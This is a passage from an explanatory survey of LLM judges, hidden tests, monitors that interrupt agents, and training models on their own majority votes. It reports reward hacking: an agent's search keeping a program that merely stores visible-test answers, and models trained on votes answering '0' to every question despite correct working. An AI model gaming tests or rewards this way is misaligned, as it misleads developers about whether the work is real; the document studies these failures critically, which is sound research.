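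On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Given the same evidence, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases, so the quality of the judge mattered. But only 12 of the 308 programs in this comparison were cheats, and the paper's other figures suggest that only four or five of those were on clear problems. People mainly reviewed programs that a judge or another check had flagged, so a cheat that no check flagged could have gone unnoticed.

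Park and Choi regard this result as support for their view, since a program written around particular tests usually contains evidence of this in its code. That is reasonable, but a critic can still judge badly when the evidence is visible, as GPT-4 did when checking graph colourings and as Advani's customer-service judges did.

Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large programs, where the relevant code is harder to find. They cite *ImpossibleBench*, in which judges were much less accurate on changes to real software projects than on contest problems.

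The hidden tests, up to ten per problem, added little to the judge's verdicts. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs that relied on shortcuts passed every test, visible and hidden. The hidden tests were picked at random from the same set as the visible ones, so they tended to have the same gaps.

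### Hidden tests of a different kind

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used hidden tests that check something else. Their agents build 30 pieces of software from a written specification, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones check whether the features work together, which the specification also requires. In a database, for instance, the visible tests might join two tables or group the rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

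gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every model, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

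Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", a term for raising a score without achieving its purpose. This is too broad, because most of the programs with gaps were incomplete rather than deceptive, and tests that combine several features are also harder to pass. But the gap shows how much a developer would overestimate the software by looking only at the visible tests. These tests don't introduce the reading errors that a prompted judge can make, so all of the overestimate comes from what they leave out.

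It also affects which program the agent keeps. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher.

Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for one database, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed it for several other programs. A better signal mainly helps when the agent can do the work but had no sign that it was necessary.

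Even a careful human supervisor can miss what the tests leave out. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of their visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it compiled a faulty program that it should have rejected. The developers had tested it on a large standard collection that contained only valid programs.

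An earlier study by the same group, which they include as an appendix, tried self-critique as a remedy. Agents made up to 100 rounds of changes to improve a visible score. At certain points, the model reviewed the code changes and visible scores and judged whether the gains were real. Like Park and Choi's judge, it couldn't see the hidden outcome. The table shows how often the visible score improved but the hidden one did not:

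| When the model reviewed its progress | 43 GPU programs | 10 algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score helped on the GPU programs but hurt results on the algorithm problems. Chance may explain much of the pattern, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Either way, a critic that sees only the visible scores was not a reliable fix.

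### More context, worse scores

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by Pan, He and colleagues (2024), the judge could see all the evidence, but its scores still became misleading. One model revised 23 human-written college application essays five times each. It also scored each version from 1 to 10 and gave written advice. Three human readers then scored every version independently, using the same criteria.

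With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed on grammar and punctuation, which have fairly definite rules. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell. GPT-4 also scored the essays too generously, but the human scores for its later versions of the essays were rising again.

The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it saw each essay alone, without the earlier versions and advice, so a lack of evidence can't explain the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge saw. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically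 significant.

Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. The study had only 23 essays in each condition, so a difference that wasn't statistically significant could still be real, and both models are now old. But a developer can easily apply the lesson by scoring the final version in a fresh call that leaves out the revision history.

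Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison often helps, but it can also make the judge far too strict. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), reference answers raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 79.4% to 84.6%, and weaker judges gained more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked text for errors against the article it was based on. Giving the judge a reference answer as well raised the share of errors it found from 84% to 93%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 31% to 70%. The judge apparently relied mainly on the reference and flagged correct sentences that differed from it.

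Judges can also disregard a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that they often fail to follow one that conflicts with what they learned in training. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced the reference for tool-using tasks with one from a different task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so its verdicts can't have depended much on the reference's content. QwQ-32B performed the same as it did without a reference, which suggests that it detected the mismatch and didn't use the reference.

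A developer can try the same swap on any critic. If a critic approves a $40 refund after reading the payment record, it should reject the refund when that record is replaced with another customer's.

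## When to interrupt an agent: re-running tasks from every step

Even a critic that reads the evidence correctly helps only if acting on its verdict improves the result. An interruption can come too late, contain bad advice or disrupt a run that was going well. *From Uncertainty to Action* measured these effects by returning to every step except the last in 1,864 recorded runs, inserting a message and letting the agent finish. Doing this with four kinds of message took about 82,000 continuations, at roughly 11 interruption points per run.

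The tasks came from AppWorld (258), ALFWorld (274) and WebShop (400), a simulated store where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, attempted each task once. The effect of a message is

Δ = score of the continued run − score of the original run

Interrupting a run that originally succeeded can only leave its result unchanged or make it worse, so re-running the successful runs measures the harm from interrupting, and re-running the failed ones measures recovery.

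### Four kinds of message

| Message | Who writes it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The agent's own model | The first requirement still to meet, and an instruction to reflect before every later action |
| Critic feedback | The same model, with tools, in a copy of the environment | A critique and a corrected next step, or nothing |
| Stronger model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The next action, which the agent carries out as written |
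| Memory-based guidance | The agent's own model, with a note on failures in other tasks | A diagnosis, up to three next actions and the note |

The critic, described in the first section, has the best evidence of the four because it can query the apps as they stood at the step in question. If it judges the run "correct", it abstains and the agent continues without a message. But the question in its prompt is what the problem with the run is, which presupposes that there is one and may encourage false alarms.

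A critic that can query the apps may still not do so. On AppWorld, Gemma's critic made about three model calls per review, while Qwen's made 1.06. A critic that queries an app needs at least one more call to read the result, so Qwen's critic apparently gave nearly all its verdicts without querying any app. It still used about 20,000 tokens per review, three times as many as Gemma's.

### Token probabilities and P(True)

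To decide when to send a message, the researchers calculated 14 signals at every step from the probabilities the model gives each token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose the agent writes a refund call of 50 tokens. It is certain of 49 of them, but at one point it gives "card" a probability of 0.6 and "credit" 0.4, and then writes "card". Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities, is

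0.6^(−1/50) = 1.01

where 1 means complete certainty. The entropy at the doubtful token is 0.97 bits, but the average over the call is only 0.02 bits. An average can therefore hide the one choice that decides whether the refund is right, which is why the signals include both the mean and the maximum entropy. Another group of signals, based on pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely the context makes the text than it would be alone.

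P(True) is closer to a critic. The model rereads its own action, followed by a question about whether it is correct, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to the answer "True". This takes only 33 extra tokens per step for Gemma if the system has kept the earlier text in memory. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that these self-assessments were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated 0.8 were right. They were less well calibrated without examples, and models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible.

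All these signals require access to token probabilities. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute, since Gemma's was 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

### Finding the run and finding the step

A classifier that combined the signals over a whole AppWorld run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. The researchers then compared how well each signal detects a failed run with how well it picks out the steps of that run where a message helps. Across the 14 signals, the rank correlation between the two was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. With so few signals, neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but these results give no reason to expect the signal that best detects failed runs to also find the right step for a message.

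The contrast is clearest for P(True). It was among the weakest detectors on Gemma, and on Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, meaning that confidence tended to be slightly higher in runs that failed. Yet it was the most consistent locator, ranking helpful steps better than chance for all four messages and both agents. It was still not a good locator. Within a failed run, the median correlation between its ranking of the steps and the measured benefit of memory-based guidance was only 0.15. For every signal, this correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs.

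Help often works best at a different step from the one where the agent goes wrong. When the researchers had the steps judged in hindsight, the first error in a recoverable run lay in its last third, while the most helpful steps were in the middle. Messages at steps judged incorrect helped less than messages at steps judged correct, probably because a message before the mistake can prevent it. For example, the best time to stop a mistaken store-credit refund may be while the agent is still reading the customer's request.

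The best step at which to interrupt also depends on the message. Within a failed run, rankings of the steps by how much a message helped correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19 between different kinds of message.

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) found that the correlation between entropy and the benefit of extra computation is positive in some model families and negative in others. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, a small Qwen model reached 37.0% alone, but 32.2% with a method that uses a fixed rule to decide when to vote among five samples. The method used 16 times as much computation as the model alone.

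### Hard tasks and bad runs

The AUROC of 0.73 may overstate how much the signals reveal about a particular run. Like the verifier's pooled score in the first section, it may partly reflect how hard the tasks are. Comparing steps within a run avoids this problem, because the task stays the same.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores the run and always gives the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and the second 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 among attempts at the same task.

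In one large collection of coding runs by Llama 3 models, a score based only on how often the model failed each task reached 0.945. Predictors that used the contents of the run did worse when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task, reaching 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. On runs by Qwen3-Coder, they stayed at about 0.50 throughout. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising runs early helped only once the figure for same-task comparisons reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

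Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Their predictors of failure had an AUROC of about 0.62, while the share of other models that failed the same issue had an AUROC of 0.92. When they knew the issue's difficulty and which model was running, reading the run improved the prediction by practically nothing. Their predictors were fairly simple text classifiers, so a better one might find more.

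An alarm that mainly detects hard tasks flags the failures that a retry is least likely to fix. But a retry can fix many failures. In a pilot with two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue.

### What a false alarm costs

In the retry loop described in the first section, wrongly rejecting a successful attempt usually just leads to another attempt, but interrupting a run that would have succeeded can make it fail. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, every kind of message lowered the average score of successful AppWorld runs when inserted at a random step. The largest average drops were 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, though the critic's message did not necessarily cause them.

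The trade-off is the same as for revised answers in the section on Voyager and Reflexion. With a success rate x, an average recovery r on failed runs and an average loss h on successful ones, interrupting every run pays only if

r > xh / (1 − x)

Gemma completed 69% of the AppWorld tasks, so with h = 0.14 a message must rescue more than 0.69 × 0.14 / 0.31, or about 31%, of the failures. For Qwen, with a success rate of 65.5% and h = 0.32, the threshold is 61%.

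Some of this harm comes from re-running the task rather than from the message. Even without a message, going back to an earlier step and continuing can turn a lucky success into a failure or an unlucky failure into a success. The inequality still holds because r and h both include these changes, but neither alone measures the effect of the message.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested the same trade-off with a small critic trained to predict failure. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of this set-up:

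| | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but it helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents had few successes to lose. Its test samples came from just 21 tasks, so it may have achieved that AUROC partly by recognizing hard tasks.

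Most of the harm came from the interruption itself. With Qwen on HotpotQA, interrupting at random just as often gave a success rate of 49%, close to the critic's 51% at the same alarm threshold. In nearly all the spoiled runs, the system interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

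Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring recovery and harm on about 50 tasks before using a critic this way. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, interruptions rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. By the inequality above, the critic should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and in the pilot it failed 89% of the time. But each pass through the pilot had only about five successes, so the estimate of harm is rough.

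On HotpotQA, a perfect alarm that interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail would add a calculated 4.0 to 7.7 points. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, although no real critic chooses perfectly.

### Equal risk, different remedies

Two runs can have the same risk of failure but need different treatment. In one, the agent may not have found the order yet, and a hint would help. In the other, it may already have issued store credit that nobody can take back. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found many such cases on ALFWorld. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best action was to hand the task to an expert in 46% of states and to give up in 48%.

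They then trained the same kind of predictor on the same inputs with different labels. They measured regret, the average shortfall from the best action in hindsight, scoring success as 1, failure as −1 and giving up as 0, minus small penalties. Predicting failure led to a regret of 0.51, and predicting the value of the handover led to 0.09. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged, because it didn't change which states ranked as riskier.

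In live tests on 300 new tasks, controllers could hand tasks from much smaller agents to GPT-5.4. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers transferred 35% of the tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded.

The advantage nearly vanished on GSM8K and HotpotQA, where the only help was a second look by the same model. For GSM8K at least, the likely reason is that the second look seldom fixed anything, so timing it well could add little. The advantage grew when Zhang and colleagues replaced the second look with the correct answer.

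### A monitor trained on the re-runs

The monitor in *From Uncertainty to Action* also learns from the effect of interruptions. It uses the 14 signals and the step number to predict Δ for a message at each step, and sends one message if the highest prediction reaches a threshold. During a run, it interrupts at the first step whose prediction reaches the threshold. It can also wait until the run ends and then roll the agent back to the step with the highest prediction.

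The threshold limits how many successful runs the monitor interrupts. For a 10% limit, the researchers set the threshold so that 10% of the successful training runs would trigger a message. They chose the limit, between 5% and 30%, that gave the best training score. If Gemma's loss per interrupted success stays at 0.14, a 10% limit reduces the loss from false alarms from 9.7 points to about 1. A monitor that also interrupts half of the failures then has to rescue only about 6% of those to offset that loss. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks.

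The table gives the results with memory-based guidance, the message the monitor normally uses. The WebShop figures are scores for how well the purchase fits the description, and the others are success rates in %:

| | No interruption | Monitor after the run | Monitor during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
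| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The average gain is 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total gain comes from Qwen on ALFWorld. The other ten results average 4.9. Some of the gain also comes from re-running part of the task. Subtracting the effect of going back without a message reduced Gemma's 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld to 5.0 and eliminated Qwen's gain on AppWorld during the run. Sending a message in every run was much riskier, since it raised Qwen's ALFWorld score by 16.5 points but lowered its AppWorld score by 9.9.

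The researchers also trained a separate monitor for each kind of message. These are the gains for Gemma in points, after and during the run, with harm already deducted:

| | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| Critic feedback | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
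| Message with the highest predicted value | 3.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 7.4 | 4.7 / 5.5 |

The critic produced a net gain in every case, but memory-based guidance did better in all six comparisons, even though its author couldn't inspect the environment. The memory note may explain the difference, because the researchers compiled it from runs that had failed external checks. Letting the monitor choose among the messages did no better overall than memory-based guidance.

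Training the monitor on measured effects mattered most when it worked after the run. On AppWorld with Gemma, a monitor trained this way reached 73.4%, while one trained only to predict failure reached 69.3%, barely above the result with no interruption. When the monitors worked during the run, the scores were 73.6% and 72.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between the researchers' random splits of the data.

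Once trained, the monitor needs no external reward, because it uses only the model's own token probabilities. But external checks had to score the continuations it was trained on, and a new agent, benchmark or kind of message requires newly scored continuations. In a similar set-up, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra re-runs, chosen where the predictor was least certain. For an agent that pays real refunds, the developer would have to run even these in a test copy of the shop.

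## Training on the model's own verdicts: majority votes and self-judgement

The monitor at the end of the previous section learned from runs that external checks had scored. Where no such checks exist, a developer can train the model on its own verdicts instead. Errors then do more damage, because a wrong verdict changes the model that produces the next round of answers and verdicts, whereas it would spoil only one task while an agent runs.

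### A reward from agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the majority vote from the section on self-consistency into a training signal. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers a question 64 times, and a program finds the most frequent final answer, y. Each answer ŷᵢ then earns

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares answers to the same question with each other. It calculates an advantage for each one,

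Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

In Shen and colleagues' earlier example, 18 of 32 samples share one wrong answer and 10 are right. Under majority voting, the 18 get an advantage of +0.88 and the other 14 get −1.13, so training suppresses the right answer. With the true label, the 10 right answers would get +1.48 and the others −0.67.

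Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested the model on the same questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions (accuracy in %):

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
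| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so the gains aren't just memorised answers. But some of the gains probably have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, training cut Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have been cut off before it gave an answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones.

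A comparison with training on true labels is more informative, because both rewards can teach a model to finish its answers. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the answers, its accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as with the vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, made the same comparison with separate training questions. They used either 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset or about 14,100 from a set called DAPO-14k, and tested on MATH-500 (accuracy in %):

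| Model and training set | Before | Majority vote | True labels | Share of the gain that the vote achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 72.4 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 71.2 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 39.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 72.4 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | 71.2 | 73.4 | 83.6 | 18% |
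| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 39.2 | 42.8 | 49.4 | 35% |

How well majority votes replace true labels evidently depends on the training questions. Qwen3-8B-Base scored higher on GSM8K after training on MATH with majority votes (89.8%) than with true labels (87.3%). But before training, it had scored only 27.8% on GSM8K's school problems, far below its score on the harder MATH-500, so it almost certainly knew the necessary mathematics already.

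### Right rewards from wrong labels

A majority vote can give mostly correct rewards even when it picks the wrong answer. On AIME 2024, the vote over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's samples was initially right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up an average of 16.6% of the samples. The other wrong answers didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly earned 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

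The 92% is only about 5 points above what a reward of 0 for every answer would have achieved. The model solved about 13% of these questions, so that rule would have been correct about 87% of the time, but it would have taught the model nothing. Whenever the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. In Shen and colleagues' audit of a run on MATH-500, such false positives made up 82% of the reward errors that remained at the end of training.

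Lucky hits also depend on wrong answers being spread across many possibilities. GPQA offers only four options per question, which may be one reason its scores barely changed.

### The pull towards the most likely answer

A simple model of training on one question shows where this reward leads. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, start from a smoother version of the vote, in which answer i earns the probability pᵢ that another sample agrees with it. In the simplest case, its probability then changes at the rate

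dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S), where S = Σ pⱼ²

S is the average reward, so answers with a probability above S become more likely and the rest become less likely. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, the right one 0.4 and another wrong one 0.1. S is then 0.42, and the three probabilities change at rates of +0.040, −0.008 and −0.032. The right answer's probability falls slowly at first, then faster as the leading answer's probability rises. The equation doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct, and the ratio of the leading answer's probability to any other answer's can only increase.

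In this model, training eventually raises the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1. This is useful when that answer is right, because a single sample then gives the same answer as a majority vote. But accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions on which the untrained model's most likely answer was right.

Training has exceeded that limit in practice. A vote over 64 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, while single answers after training were right on 83.4%. The equation assumes that accuracy on each question changes independently, but all questions share the model's parameters. A method learned on a question where the vote was right can therefore help the model on one where the vote was wrong.

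According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, these methods are harder to design because there is no formal account of when such labels can be trusted. Sharing parameters across questions makes that account harder to give, because a shortcut can spread from one question to another just as a useful approach can.

### The same answer to every question

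A model that gives the same answer to every question earns full reward, because all its samples agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Other researchers then observed models doing something close to this.

One of the test questions in *Co-rewarding* asks for

3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3))

as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and for the sum m + n. A model trained on majority votes correctly works out 109/33 and adds the two numbers to get 142. It then states that the value of m + n is 0.

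In that study, training on majority votes collapsed on both training sets. The models included Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, and Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DAPO-14k. The reward quickly reached its maximum and responses became short, while the accuracy of the voted labels rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. The scores in the table above were therefore probably measured before the collapse.

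Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 questions from physics, chemistry and biology, using a majority vote over 16 samples to set the reward. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that preparing a sucrose solution required 68.4 g of sucrose, but gave "0" as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, τ₀/k, and again answered "0". Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because the vote counted only the final answer.

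The single-question model predicts instead that each question converges on its own most common answer, which is unlikely to be "0" for a question about sucrose. A constant answer probably spreads because the same parameters produce the answers to all the questions. Making "0" more likely on one question also makes it more likely on others, and each question where it becomes the most common answer strengthens the effect.

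Once all the samples give the same answer, they get equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the model. Switching to true labels wouldn't help, because identical wrong answers would also get equal rewards. The developer would have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

A developer without labels can easily miss the collapse because the reward, their only measure of performance, is high. But they can easily spot when the model gives the same answer to unrelated questions or when its responses suddenly get shorter.

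In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, improved steadily when trained on its own majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics questions while its reward rose. After the corresponding base model was trained further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions, majority-vote training improved it substantially, but not when the solutions left out the reasoning.

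A reward based on the model's own certainty, without any vote, did worse still. It collapsed in every set-up. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by separating the labels from the model being trained. In one version, a slowly changing copy of the model generates the answers for the majority vote. Training stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k, and this version raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MATH-500 score after training on DAPO-14k from 78.6% to 80.6%, still well below the 86.6% reached with true labels. In another version, the answers to a reworded question supply the label for the original. Training with this version stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k.

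### Why many wrong votes do little harm

A high rate of wrong labels isn't enough to explain the collapses. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on true labels after replacing some with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the answer a mistaken majority vote would produce. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were replaced.

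Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. GRPO updates the model on a batch of questions at once by summing each question's contribution. Suppose that 100 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about √100, or 10, rather than the 100 it would have if they all pointed the same way. The useful parts of the update share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the batch size. In a large batch, unrelated errors become negligible by comparison.

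To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the update that the vote produces with the one from true labels, using the same answers. They measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. After correction for chance differences between batches, it was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all five models they tested. The table shows what happened with other kinds of error, all on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

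| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with errors chosen by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with errors chosen by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Answer length alone | – | −0.42 |

(The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Random errors left the direction unchanged, but the same share of errors made by following a rule nearly destroyed it. The rule rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, so every error pushed the model towards shorter answers.

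This also explains how training can repair a wrong majority. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the batch's update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them. Among 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which the model didn't train on, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples from the same model would produce by chance.

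The comparison leaves out the questions where the vote is most harmful, which are those where every sampled answer is wrong. On these questions the vote still rewards a wrong answer, while true labels give every answer the same reward and so produce no update to compare with. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the comparison covers 164 of the 256 questions in the batch. On the other 92, the sampled answers were either all right or all wrong.

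These omitted questions may help explain why training on true labels still gives higher accuracy over a whole run. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and training on true labels had raised it by 26.2. But the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% after training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true labels. So training on votes mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more often, as the single-question model predicts, while training on true labels also improved the majority answer. Doubling the batch didn't reliably close the gap.

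Wilson and colleagues studied only short runs, whereas Rahman and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after 500 steps. There were also early signs of trouble, as the share of answers that a program could read fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, and errors added up across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The two studies are compatible, because answering "0" to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. Early in training, errors are specific to each question and cancel out. If one error starts to spread across questions, a larger batch no longer helps.

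### Keeping other answers alive

Many proposed remedies reward exploration, meaning that they keep the model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong this pressure must be. In one version, a term of strength c pulls the n possible answers towards equal probability. If one answer leads with probability M and the others are equally likely, the pull prevents it from taking over when

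c > M(1 − M) n / (n − 1)

for M below one half. With ten possible answers, c must exceed 0.10 if all start equal, 0.18 if the leader starts at 0.2 and 0.27 if it starts at 0.4. Once the leader has half the probability, the threshold stays at 0.28. Preventing a takeover is therefore easiest early in training. Below 0.10, almost every start ends with the initial favourite in the lead. These values apply to the smoother reward, and the real majority vote needs a considerably stronger pull. Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only how fast the favourite takes over.

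The minimum size of a bonus for rare answers also depends on where the developer adds it. If it is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it must exceed 1/ln(G − 1) for G samples, or about 0.37 for 16 samples. A bonus added after the division must be two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but single answers were less accurate than with the vote alone. They use "collapse" in a narrower sense here, to mean that at least 95% of the samples for one question agree. Developers want that agreement when the answer is right, so preventing it has a drawback.

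Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority, because it doesn't change the answers' ranking. It only keeps the right answer available for another method to find.

### Correcting the vote with a few labels

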